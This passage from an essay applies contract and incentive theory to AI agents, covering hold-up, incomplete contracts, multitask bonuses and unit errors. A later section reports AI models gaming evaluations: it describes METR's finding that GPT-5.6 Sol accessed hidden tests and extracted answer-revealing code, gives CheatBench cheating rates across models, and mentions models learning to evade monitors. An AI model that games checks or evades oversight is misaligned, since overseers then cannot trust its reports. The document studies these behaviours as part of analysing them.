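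DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure conditional on the other side's commitments. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that fixes its actions and controls whether it reveals its private information. B's device reveals B's strength only if A's device commits A to offering a fair split and leaving the weak point alone. If A submits anything else, B's device reveals nothing and punishes A as the agreement prescribes. They prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it would expect if the others punished it while keeping their own information secret. Because the disclosures are verified, the agreement doesn't have to give anyone a reason to tell the truth, the requirement that causes the loss in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

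In the clinic's case, each side could commit to trading at the midpoint between the clinic's value and the firm's cost whenever the value was higher, and to revealing its own figure only if the other had made the same commitment. With a value of $600 and a cost of $450, they would trade at $525. On average, they would collect the full $167 gain from trade instead of $141. Enforcement makes it safe for the firm to reveal its cost, because the clinic can't use the information to push the price down. But the method works only because each side learns what the deal is worth to the other, so it needs both enforcement and knowledge of goals, or at least of the part of them that affects the price.

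DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack these abilities, and they present the result as an upper limit on how well self-interested agents could cooperate. In the basic version, the devices also have to recognise each other exactly, as Tennenholtz's copies do, so DiGiovanni and Clifton construct a sturdier version based on Oesterheld's simulating program. The two sides still have to choose a rule for dividing the gains. The midpoint seems natural, but other rules that left both sides with something could be equally stable, so choosing among them brings back the problem of the seaway.

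The hardest requirement may be the proof itself. A firm could show signed invoices for its costs. The most the clinic would pay is harder to establish, because it depends on how its director weighs the clean records against everything else the money could buy. Attestation could confirm a limit written in an AI agent's instructions, but the director could have set that limit below what she would really pay. If the agent sets the limit itself, the proof would have to come from inspecting its neural network for its goals.

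## Terms that cannot be written in advance

Even a mechanism that never fails can carry out only the terms it contains, and almost every contract is incomplete, meaning that its terms don't cover every case that matters. The clinic and the firm might not think of a case, as with the two dangerous drugs, or they might decide that it is too unlikely to be worth an hour of negotiation. Or a clause might be useless because it depends on a fact that both can see but neither can prove to a court, an evaluator or a program, such as whether the firm's agent worked carefully. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable.

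*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a dispute from around 1900. The Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season, plus two cents per salmon. Once the company had shipped them to Alaska, the men refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents. They may have thought the company's nets were inadequate, or they may have been taking advantage of a company that was far from any other crew. A district court decided for the fishermen and an appeal court for the company. A century later, the legal scholar Debora Threedy found that neither court had fully understood the facts, some of which supported the fishermen and some the company.

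### The hold-up problem

If the fishermen had no good reason, their demand was a hold-up. In a hold-up, one side waits until the other has made an investment that is worth little outside the deal, and then asks for better terms. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) and Hart and John Moore (1988) built much of the theory of incomplete contracts on this problem. The main harm is that people who expect a hold-up invest less in the first place.

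Holden and Malani give an example, with invented figures, in which Corning makes a piece of glass for Apple's phone. The glass is worth $32 to Apple and costs Corning $16 to make. Apple can raise the value of the glass to $40 by spending $5 on the phone's design. Corning can cut its cost to $10 by spending $5 on its process. Both should spend the money, since Apple's $5 adds $8 of value and Corning's saves $6. The deal would then yield $40 − $10 − $5 − $5 = $20, compared with $16 if neither spends anything.

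But new designs and processes are hard to describe in advance, so the contract doesn't mention them, and the two companies renegotiate the price once they know what the glass is worth and what it costs. If they split the gains equally, Corning keeps only $3 of the $6 it saved, and Apple keeps $4 of its $8. Neither will spend $5 for that, so they lose a possible net gain of $4. Enforcement doesn't help, because nobody has broken a term. Knowing the other side's goals doesn't help either, because both companies already know all the figures when they bargain.

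Grossman and Hart's remedy was ownership. Suppose the firm writes a tool that works only on the clinic's records. If the firm owns the tool, it can raise the price next year, and the clinic would have to start again with someone else if it refused to pay. If the clinic owns the tool, it can hire another operator, so it can safely spend money fitting its own systems to the tool. But then the firm has less reason to improve the tool, so the parties have to decide whose spending matters more.

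### A contract about gains and losses

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, gave the strongest argument that unforeseen events need not matter. They accept that the parties may be unable to describe what will happen. But economists who assume this also assume that the parties can forecast their possible gains and losses, since otherwise they couldn't decide how much to invest. Maskin and Tirole point out that the parties could then write the contract in terms of those gains and losses and fill in the physical details later.

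They give a simple case that fits the clinic. Suppose the clinic will need one particular service next year. Nobody knows yet what it will be, but everyone knows it will be worth $1,000 to the clinic and any other service will be worth nothing. Under the contract, which doesn't describe the service, the firm will propose one next year, and the clinic will either accept it and pay $1,000 or refuse it and pay nothing. The firm earns money only by proposing the right service, so it will propose that one. The clinic and the firm can divide the gain however they like through a payment at signing.

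The clinic could refuse the right service and then offer $500 for it, so the contract works only if the parties can commit not to renegotiate.

When the values are also uncertain, the contract has to get the parties to reveal them. One side announces which services are possible and what each is worth to both sides, and the other side may challenge the announcement. If the firm suspects that the clinic has understated the value of a service, it can make the clinic choose between that service and a sum of money slightly above the stated value. If the clinic picks the service, it shows that it lied and pays a large fine. The threat of a challenge keeps both sides honest, so nobody has to carry one out. With a small addition to the procedure, the parties need only name a single action when the time comes.

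Maskin and Tirole proved that, under certain conditions, parties who cannot describe everything in advance do as well as they would if they could. Both parties must learn the facts afterwards, and an outsider must be able to tell whether a proposed action is feasible. The parties must also either be able to rule out renegotiation or be at least slightly averse to risk.

The theorem doesn't cover facts that affect nobody's gains once they have happened. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, widgets come out blue if the worker tries hard and red otherwise, and the buyer doesn't care about the colour. Paying only for blue widgets would be an ideal contract. But if nobody foresaw the colours, no later procedure can recover the information, because neither side's preferences depend on it any more. An AI agent's work may leave many such traces, for example the order in which it opened files.

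Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that the costs of foreseeing and writing terms matter in practice, but they object that the theory had not explained why perfectly rational parties could not get around those costs. Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which the parties cannot rule out renegotiation. In that model, as the number of services the parties might need grows, even the best contract becomes worth no more than no contract.

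### Small disagreements about the facts

Maskin and Tirole's procedure also requires common knowledge, meaning that both sides know the facts, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) examines what happens when this is only almost true.

Their example comes from Hart and Moore. Here the clinic is the buyer, and the figures are in dollars. The cleaned file is worth $1,400 to the clinic if it is good and $1,000 if it is mediocre. Both sides can see which it is, but a court can't. They want the clinic to pay what the file is worth, so they agree on the following procedure:

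1. The clinic declares the file good or mediocre. If it says "good", it pays $1,400 and the procedure ends.
2. If it says "mediocre", the firm can accept $1,000 or challenge the declaration.
3. If the firm challenges, the clinic pays a $900 fine and can then buy the file for $600. If it buys, the firm receives the fine as well as the $600. If it refuses, the firm must pay a $900 fine too, and a coin toss decides who gets the file.

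Suppose the file is good and the clinic says "mediocre". If the firm challenges, the clinic can gain $800 by buying the file or an average of $700 from the coin toss, so it buys. The firm collects $1,500, which is more than the $1,000 it would have accepted, so it challenges. After the fine, the clinic is $100 worse off than if it had told the truth. If the file is mediocre, buying gives the clinic $400 and the coin toss gives it $500, so it refuses to buy, and the firm loses by challenging. The clinic therefore tells the truth in both cases.

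Now suppose that each side judges the quality from evidence that is almost always right, and that the clinic's evidence is much better than the firm's. If the clinic always tells the truth, a firm that thinks the file is good but hears "mediocre" will conclude that it made a mistake and won't challenge. The clinic can then save $400 by calling a good file mediocre, so always telling the truth can't be an equilibrium, however rare the errors are. Aghion and colleagues proved that the outcome doesn't come close to honesty even if both sides can randomise. With slightly different errors, there is also an equilibrium in which the clinic always says "mediocre" and the firm never challenges.

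Other procedures have the same problem. The clinic's rule raises the price when the file is better, although neither side likes the old price any less. Aghion and colleagues proved that, for any step-by-step procedure meant to carry out a rule with this feature, some arbitrarily small errors produce a bad equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the procedure has finitely or countably many possible moves.

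*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that Aghion and colleagues allow too many kinds of error, since people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else. The procedure above still fails, because the firm stops challenging exactly when it thinks the clinic knows better. Experiments give more support to Maskin and Tirole. Holden and Malani report laboratory tests by Aghion, Fehr, Holden and Wilkening (2017), in which such procedures fell short of full honesty in proportion to how much the two sides' information differed. Two agents with nearly the same information might therefore fall only a little short of full honesty.

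Even when the procedure works best, strangers can't ignore each other's goals, because it removes the need to foresee events only if each side knows what the outcome is worth to the other.

### Whether a blockchain solves hold-up

The Apple and Corning problem has a theoretical solution, published in 1994 by the economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey. Before either company spends anything, they agree on a default trade that Corning can insist on, and they give Apple the right to make a single offer that Corning must take or leave. In Holden and Malani's figures, the default is a 5/6 chance of trading the glass, for a payment of $23.33. Corning then ends up with $10 whether or not it spends $5 on its process, so a slight adjustment is enough to make it invest. Apple will offer Corning terms worth no more than the default and keep the rest. Apple therefore receives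 the full $8 from its own investment, so it invests too, and the deal yields $20.

The scheme fails if Apple can make a second offer or refuse the default trade. A penalty would prevent this, but courts often refuse to enforce penalties, and the two companies could agree to cancel one afterward. Holden and Malani propose putting the penalty in a smart contract. If Apple breaks the procedure, the program transfers Apple's money to randomly chosen accounts and publishes their private keys, so that the first person to use the keys can take it. Neither the companies nor a court could then reverse the payment.

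Apple and Corning could also get around the penalty by signing a second contract that offsets the first. Holden and Malani suggest that the program could treat a later sale at a lower price as a breach, but concede that this would also punish an honest price cut after costs had fallen. Where the parties don't know enough to design the procedure, they can only lock in the original terms, which is worthwhile only if they expect hold-up to cost more than the lost flexibility.

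Blockchains therefore help with commitment, but they can't make the parties agree on the facts. Holden and Malani say that their solution doesn't overcome the common-knowledge problem, though they think open records may reduce it. Malani advised a company that uses blockchain technology, and both consulted for a startup in the field while writing the paper. They say neither connection bears on their argument.

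They also count it as an advantage that a program applies its text literally. In their example, a supplier must deliver a widget on Friday or pay $150, and a hurricane destroys the factory on Tuesday. A court might excuse the supplier, but a program with no term for hurricanes would collect the $150. The parties can predict this and allow for it in the price, but only if they think of hurricanes. The program gives a definite answer in every case, even when neither party would have chosen it.

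Proof-carrying contracts like the one for the family's trip do better here, because they state what must always be true. If a hotel closes unexpectedly, the agency's agent still can't spend more than 2,000 EUR. But if the only free room in town would bring the total to 2,300 EUR, the family has to renegotiate with an agency that knows they are stranded, and the limit doesn't protect them from a hold-up.

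### Promises that depend on the future

Many people rely on their relationship to handle events they did not foresee. A relational contract is an informal agreement that both sides keep because continuing the relationship is worth more to them than breaking the agreement.

Suppose the firm has promised to check doubtful duplicates by hand, and the clinic could see that it had stopped but couldn't prove it to anyone. Skipping the checks would save the firm $100 once, and the clinic would never again rely on its word. Dealing on trust is worth $12 a year more to the firm than its best alternative, starting next year. At an interest rate of 10%, an endless income of $12 a year is worth $120 today, because $120 in a bank would pay $12 a year. The firm would lose $120 to gain $100, so it keeps its promise. In general, the promise holds if

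gain from a breach ≤ yearly surplus ÷ interest rate.

Now suppose that better verification tools become available. If the clinic stopped trusting the firm, the two could still do business under formal terms, which would be worth $4 a year more to the firm than its old alternative. If trust adds nothing on top of the new tools, the yearly surplus falls to $8, worth $80 today, and the firm now gains by breaking its promise. The clinic then loses the checks that only the promise secured, even though the firm's character hasn't changed and the new tools work perfectly.

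*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) proved that if a formal measure of a worker's performance is good enough, an employer's informal promise of a bonus cannot survive, even if it would have produced ideal effort. In the paper's model, the employer can pay a formal bonus for something a court can measure, such as the quantity of output, and promise another for good work as judged by a supervisor. Only the employer's concern for its reputation enforces the second bonus. Before the worker's outside wage is subtracted, the formal bonus alone earns the employer 1/(1 + *v*) of what an ideal contract would earn, where *v* is larger the more the formal measure misleads. As *v* approaches zero, the formal bonus does nearly as well as the ideal contract, so the employer has little to lose by breaking its promise.

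Better formal terms can also strengthen a promise. If they raised the yearly surplus from $12 to $15, the firm would resist a temptation of up to $150. Baker and colleagues show that this can happen when a better measure makes the continuing relationship more valuable. They mention the welding company Lincoln Electric, which pays workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay comes from a bonus based on management's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

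None of this requires goodwill, but the clinic still needs a rough idea of how much the firm would gain from a breach, how much it cares about next year's income, and whether it expects to be in business then.

### Evidence from businesses and a laboratory

The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businesspeople and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963). The businesspeople often planned deals loosely and settled disputes without mentioning the contract or threatening to sue. When one maker of printed packaging checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956, it found that 60% to 75% lacked agreed terms or a binding contract. Macaulay called the study preliminary, and his interviews can't show how typical these companies were, but they do show that established firms can do a lot of business with contracts that leave much unsettled.

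In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger surveyed managers who bought information services from outside companies. More detailed contracts tended to go with closer cooperation, and managers were more satisfied with the service where they had both. This suggests that formal terms often support relationships, unlike in the example where better tools destroyed the promise. But a survey can't easily show which caused which. Managers may write longer contracts with suppliers they already get on with, and the survey would miss relationships that formal terms had prevented.

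*Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) tests a different drawback of leaving terms open. In its laboratory market, buyers offered either a fixed price or a price range, and sellers competed for the contracts. Under a range, the buyer chose the exact price once both sides knew the seller's costs. The seller could then deliver normal or low quality. Low quality hurt the buyer badly and gained the seller nothing. Sellers chose it in about 6% of trades at a fixed price, but in about a quarter of comparable trades under a range, even though they received higher prices on average under the range. Many seem to have felt entitled to a price near the top of the range and punished buyers who paid less. But the range also allowed trade when high costs would have ruled it out at a fixed price.

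The subjects were people, who can feel cheated. It is not known whether AI agents would retaliate in the same way, but a similar experiment could test it.

### What changes for AI agents

AI agents should make contracts cheaper to write. ARIA points out that sharing sensitive data privately now takes custom legal agreements and specialist cryptography, which a large drug company can afford but a clinic can't. It expects agents to set up such a deal in seconds rather than days. The clinic could then include cases too unlikely to justify an hour of a lawyer's time. Agents might also foresee more cases, though two agents that run on the same model could overlook the same ones. But adding clauses doesn't make a fact verifiable. The clinic still couldn't prove that the firm had stopped checking duplicates by hand unless someone found a way to record those checks.

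Faster renegotiation helps when costs have actually changed, because the agents can adjust the price immediately. But it also makes it easier for one side to reopen a deal when the other has most to lose. An AI agent might be able to prevent this by running attested software that ignores new offers, which is the commitment Maskin and Tirole's contracts need, but the software would also ignore reasonable offers.

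Promises that depend on the future are harder for a short-lived agent. If the firm starts a new copy of its agent for each job and deletes it afterwards, that copy has no future income to lose. The relationship can still work if a longer-lived party would bear the cost of a breach. Baker and colleagues note that the single worker in their model could be an endless series of workers, each living for one period, if each learns what happened before. The employer, who might break the promise, has to last. Likewise, the clinic could send a different agent each time, as long as each one could read the record of past deals. The firm would have to last, lose business after a breach and control what its agents do.

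The firm may not expect to last either. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the relationship ends for an unrelated reason. The $12 a year is then worth about $108 today, which is still more than the $100 the firm could gain by cheating. If the chance is 5%, the income is worth only $76, and the firm does better by breaking its promise. The promise holds only if the chance is a little under 2% a year or lower, which is a demanding standard for a new company in a fast-moving market. Reputation may not fill the gap, since Vatiero points out in *Smart contracts and transaction costs* that smart contract users often hide behind pseudonyms. A firm that can return under a new name risks much less by cheating.

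Agents can also make promises easier to keep by dividing up the work. If the clinic sends its records in 50 small batches, the firm saves only $2 by skipping the checks on any one batch, while the future business it would lose is still worth about $120. This works when the clinic can detect each breach soon after it happens. It doesn't work for secret copying, because the firm could keep a copy of every batch and sell them all after the last one.

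## Agreements in which only some terms can be checked

Some of the clinic's terms are easy to verify and others are not. If the firm's agent has to look up each missing date in the patient's notes, a program can log every lookup, but no program can confirm that the agent thought hard about whether two entries belong to the same patient. The clinic could pay extra for the dates and leave the duplicates to the firm's good sense or to a relational contract. But *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) proves that rewarding only the checkable task can be worse than rewarding neither, even if courts enforce every contract perfectly.

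In "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could measure output and reward it. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers may neglect even the basic skills that the tests do measure. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

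### How a bonus can ruin a job

Suppose the firm spends *t*₁ hours on dates, which the clinic can verify, and *t*₂ hours on doubtful duplicates, which it can't, for a total of *T* hours. The first 4 hours cost the firm nothing because its agent would otherwise be idle. Beyond that, the cost is (*T* − 4)²/2, so a fifth hour costs 0.5 and a sixth costs another 1.5. The clinic's benefit is *t*₁ × *t*₂, so neither task is worth anything without the other.

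If the clinic pays a fixed fee and asks for 2 hours on each task, the firm has no reason to refuse, because working 4 hours is no burden to it, however it divides them. The benefit is 2 × 2 = 4.

Now suppose the clinic adds a bonus of 1 for each verified hour on dates. Hours on duplicates still earn nothing extra, so the firm spends all its time on dates. After *T* hours, extra time costs the firm *T* − 4 an hour, so it stops at *T* = 5, where that cost equals the bonus. The benefit is 5 × 0 = 0, and the clinic has paid the fee and a bonus of 5 for a worthless file. A bonus of 0.01 would also make the file worthless, because the firm would work 4.01 hours, all of them on dates.

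The firm hasn't broken a term, and the check on its hours worked perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a general version of this result for cases where a worker can move attention freely between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus an amount proportional to measured performance, the best one pays only the fixed sum, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

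Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, but homeowners can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design midway, which makes the deadline meaningless.

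The fixed fee works only if the firm will do as the clinic asks when it gains nothing by refusing. No gate can guarantee this, so the clinic needs some idea of what the firm wants. If the firm valued idle time, it might take the fixed fee and do nothing. If it cared enough about the patients, it might keep working on the duplicates despite the bonus.

A rule that takes no effort to obey doesn't cause this problem. A gate that blocks leaks, for example, takes none of the firm's time away from the duplicates. But some enforcement does take effort. If finding proofs for the Airlock took 1 of the 4 free hours, the remaining 3 would give the clinic at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 instead of 4, and the clinic would have to decide whether the protection was worth the difference.

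### When a bonus helps

Let *B*₁ be the value to the clinic of another hour on dates, and *B*₂ the value of another hour on duplicates. Let *k* be the number of hours the firm takes away from duplicates for each hour it adds on dates. If the clinic can measure the date work exactly and the firm would do some of each task anyway, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per hour on dates comes to

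bonus = *B*₁ − *kB*₂.

Suppose *B*₁ is 10 and *B*₂ is 8. If each extra hour on dates takes half an hour from duplicates, the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. If it takes an hour and a half, the best bonus is 10 − 12 = −2, so the clinic would do better to discourage extra work on dates. The value of *k* can also be negative, because work on dates can make work on duplicates easier. For example, someone who reads a patient's notes to find a date may notice that the patient has a second entry. If each extra hour on dates leads the firm to spend another quarter of an hour on duplicates, the best bonus is 10 + 2 = 12.

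The tasks have to complement each other in the firm's costs. In the worked example, they do so only in the clinic's benefit, since removing duplicates is worth more to the clinic when the dates are good. This gives the firm no reason to work on duplicates, so the bonus still ruins the job.

A bonus is also safe if the unmeasured task matters little. If the clinic's benefit were 3*t*₁ + *t*₂, it would want the firm to spend all 4 free hours on dates, for a benefit of 12. A bonus of 3 would raise the time spent on dates to 7 hours and the benefit to 21. Subtracting the firm's cost of 4.5 leaves 16.5.

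Another safe case is when the worker owns whatever the unmeasured effort improves. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food restaurants that a chain owns with those it franchises. Franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus. A manager with a large bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, but a franchisee would bear that loss. The clinic could pay the firm more for speed if the firm also had to pay for any errors found later.

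### AI systems that pass a check and miss its purpose

In the worked example, the firm at least does the task that earns the bonus. AI systems sometimes pass a check without doing the task it was meant to verify, much as the South Carolina teacher raised her students' scores without teaching them.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about one task's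 hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
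| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. Based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks.

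The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because an automatic test records only that a solution passed. Someone still has to judge whether the model solved the problem in the intended way. METR can judge this because it sees how the model worked, but the clinic may see only the finished file.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret without access to the developer's systems.

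The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has built CheatBench, a benchmark that compares how often models take such shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. The benchmark doesn't measure how often each model would cheat on the clinic's records, but the gap between 11% and 78% is a reason for the clinic to ask which model the firm uses.

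Developers train these models in a way that resembles paying a bonus on the measured task. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This works best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also tried to measure judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

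Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks have the same bias because they favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Naam cites OpenAI and Google data suggesting that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmarks imply.

None of this shows that models hold back effort on judgement tasks, as the firm does in the worked example. They may just be worse at those tasks. The clinic ends up with badly handled duplicates either way, but the two causes need different remedies. A fixed fee might restore effort that a bonus had drawn away, but it can't supply an ability the model never learned. The clinic also can't change the rewards the developer used in training.

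### Redesigning the job

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Suppose the clinic hires two firms, each with 4 free hours, and pays fixed fees. Together they can work 4 hours on each task, for a benefit of 16. If instead one firm does only dates, with a bonus of 4 an hour, and the other does only duplicates for a fixed fee, the first works 8 hours and the second works 4, for a benefit of 32. The extra hours cost the first firm 8, leaving a net benefit of 24. The bonus no longer does any harm, because the firm that earns it isn't responsible for duplicates.

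Dividing tasks this way is easier with AI agents, since a firm can run a separate agent for each task. Google DeepMind's rule of splitting a job until someone can verify each part relies on this. But two agents that run on the same model share whatever tendencies its training produced, so separating their tasks doesn't stop them from taking shortcuts if the model is prone to it. Some tasks also can't be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of the quantity and quality of output, since a worker can always work faster by taking less care.

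The clinic could also restrict what else the firm's agent does. Suppose another client offers the firm 1 for each hour of work. The clinic's fixed fee doesn't depend on hours, so the firm spends 5 hours on the other client's job and none on the clinic's. The clinic can't outbid the other client, because a bonus on dates would draw time away from duplicates. If the clinic can forbid outside work until its own job is done, the firm goes back to spending 2 hours on dates and 2 on duplicates.

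Holmstrom and Milgrom show that restrictions on a worker's other activities should be tighter when the main job is harder to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom to do personal business at work, because the commission gives them a reason to return to selling. An official on a fixed salary has no such reason, which may be why bureaucracies have so many rules.

Restrictions of this kind are much easier to impose on an AI agent, which can run inside something like the Airlock. The firm could still save money by switching to a cheaper model, but attestation would reveal the change of software. Restrictions can also rule out useful activities. For example, an agent that can't contact anyone outside the clinic's job can't ask a pharmacist about two dangerous drugs.

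If the clinic found a way to verify the work on duplicates, it could ask for 4 hours on each task and pay only if the firm had done both. The benefit would be 16 and the firm's cost 8, a net gain of 8 instead of 4. Using AI agents would make part of this verification easier, because software can record everything they read and write. A record shows that an agent opened both entries, but someone still has to judge whether it drew the right conclusion. A second AI agent could do that cheaply, but current models are weak at some kinds of judgement. Asking several agents may not help much, because agents with the same training data tend to fail on the same inputs, so most of them can be confidently wrong together (Mittal, 2026, *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*).

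Random audits can replace full verification when it costs too much. Suppose the firm saves $100 by skipping the hand checks, and an expert can always detect this by redoing them for $150. If the clinic audits one job in ten, the audits cost it an average of $15 a job, and the firm has no reason to cheat if it would lose more than $1,000 when caught. That is more than its $500 fee, so it would have to post a bond that it forfeits if it fails an audit.

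Mittal proposes several such measures for markets in which AI agents hire one another. The client can slip in tasks whose answers it already knows. An independent tester can publish a signed record of an evaluation that anyone can rerun, and can post a bond that it loses if the results turn out to be inflated. Old test results expire whenever a provider changes the model behind its agent. Mittal argues that agents will describe their abilities honestly once they lose more by exaggerating than they gain. This is an analysis, and the paper reports no new measurements.

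AI agents may help with audits more than with any other remedy, because software can mix planted duplicates into every batch at almost no cost. But an agent may recognise a test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment. The planted records have to look like real ones, and the clinic should sometimes have a person audit real records. A bond gives only the firm a reason to behave well, so the agent's behaviour improves only if the firm chooses, trains or supervises it better.

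### When control lowers willing effort

Control might also reduce effort in a job with only one task, if people resent being controlled. This is a prediction about what the monitored person will do, unlike the claim that monitoring someone rules out trusting them. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the prediction in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006).

In their experiment, each pair had an employer and a worker, who started with 120 points. The worker could give up any number of points, and the employer received 2 points for each. The employer first chose whether to require a minimum or leave the worker free. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the experiment. Workers said what they would give in each case before they learned what the employer had chosen. A purely selfish worker would give nothing if free and the minimum if not, so an employer paired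 with one would always gain from requiring the minimum.

With a minimum of 5, workers gave an average of about 25 points when left free and only about 12 when controlled. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 23 when free and 18 when controlled. With a minimum of 20, they gave about 17 when free and 25 when controlled. Employers therefore received less by imposing a minimum of 5 or 10, but more by imposing 20. Most workers who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

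*Hidden Costs of Control*, a later replication study with nearly the same title as the original, repeated the versions with low and medium minimums three times, with 364 subjects in all. Its results "largely conflict" with the original. Control still made some workers give less, but the effect was mostly small. The subjects' answers to Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about how motivated they would feel in imaginary jobs did not show the same conflict. People may predict more resentment than they act on when money is at stake. The reaction may also depend on how the employer imposes control, since a minimum that applies to everyone is less insulting than one aimed at a particular worker.

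There seems to be no good evidence yet of a similar effect in AI agents. Evidence about instructions, if anything, points the other way. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that instructions as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But these findings concern instructions, not restrictions, and less cheating doesn't show that a model took more care over work that nobody checked.

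Experiments that offer a language model imaginary money would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on human writing might well report that control demotivates it, as people do in questionnaires, and then work exactly as before. Monitoring could also backfire without any resentment. Mazeika warns that models trained under a monitor may learn that evading it is the most efficient way to earn the reward.

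The clinic could test for the effect directly, using records whose doubtful duplicates an expert has already settled. It could give the same records to several hundred copies of an agent, tell half of them that a gate will reject any file with fewer than 200 merged entries, and compare how well the two groups handled the cases that the gate doesn't count. If the group told about the gate did worse, the minimum might have made the agents less careful, or it might only have drawn their attention to the number of merged entries. A third group with a minimum for something easy and unrelated, such as the number of files opened, would help to separate the two explanations.

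## Whether both sides mean the same thing by the terms

Even perfect checks and well-designed payments fail if the clinic and the firm read the same words or numbers differently. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a contractor's software gave thruster data in pound-force seconds and the navigation team treated the figures as newton-seconds.

On its way to Mars, the Mars Climate Orbiter occasionally fired its thrusters to remove momentum that had built up in its flywheels. After each firing, a program on Earth wrote the strength of the push to a file, which the navigation software used to calculate the craft's course. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the program wrote its figures in pound-force seconds, and the navigation software read them as newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 445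 newton-seconds went into the calculation as 100 newton-seconds.

Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The navigators were aiming for a first pass 226 kilometres above Mars. Later estimates put the craft at about 57 kilometres, and engineers thought 80 was the lowest it could survive.

Checking the file's signature and format would not have revealed the wrong units. A valid signature would have shown that the figures came from the right sender and that nobody had altered them, and both were true. A format check would have shown that each entry was a number in the right place, but a number looks the same in either unit. Format errors kept the navigators from using the file for the first four months of the flight. Engineers had fixed these by April 1999, but the figures were still in the wrong units.

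The project's interface specification required newton-seconds, and the navigators assumed that the other program complied. Software on the craft also calculated the changes in velocity, in the correct units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators learned this only long after launch. NASA's investigators thought that an early comparison of those figures with the tracking data might have uncovered the problem.

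### Units, boundaries and missing concepts

The clinic's file could have a similar fault if the clinic writes 3 April as 03/04 and the firm's program reads it as 4 March. When two sides record the same thing in different units or formats, the mismatch is easy to fix once somebody notices it, because one rule converts every entry.

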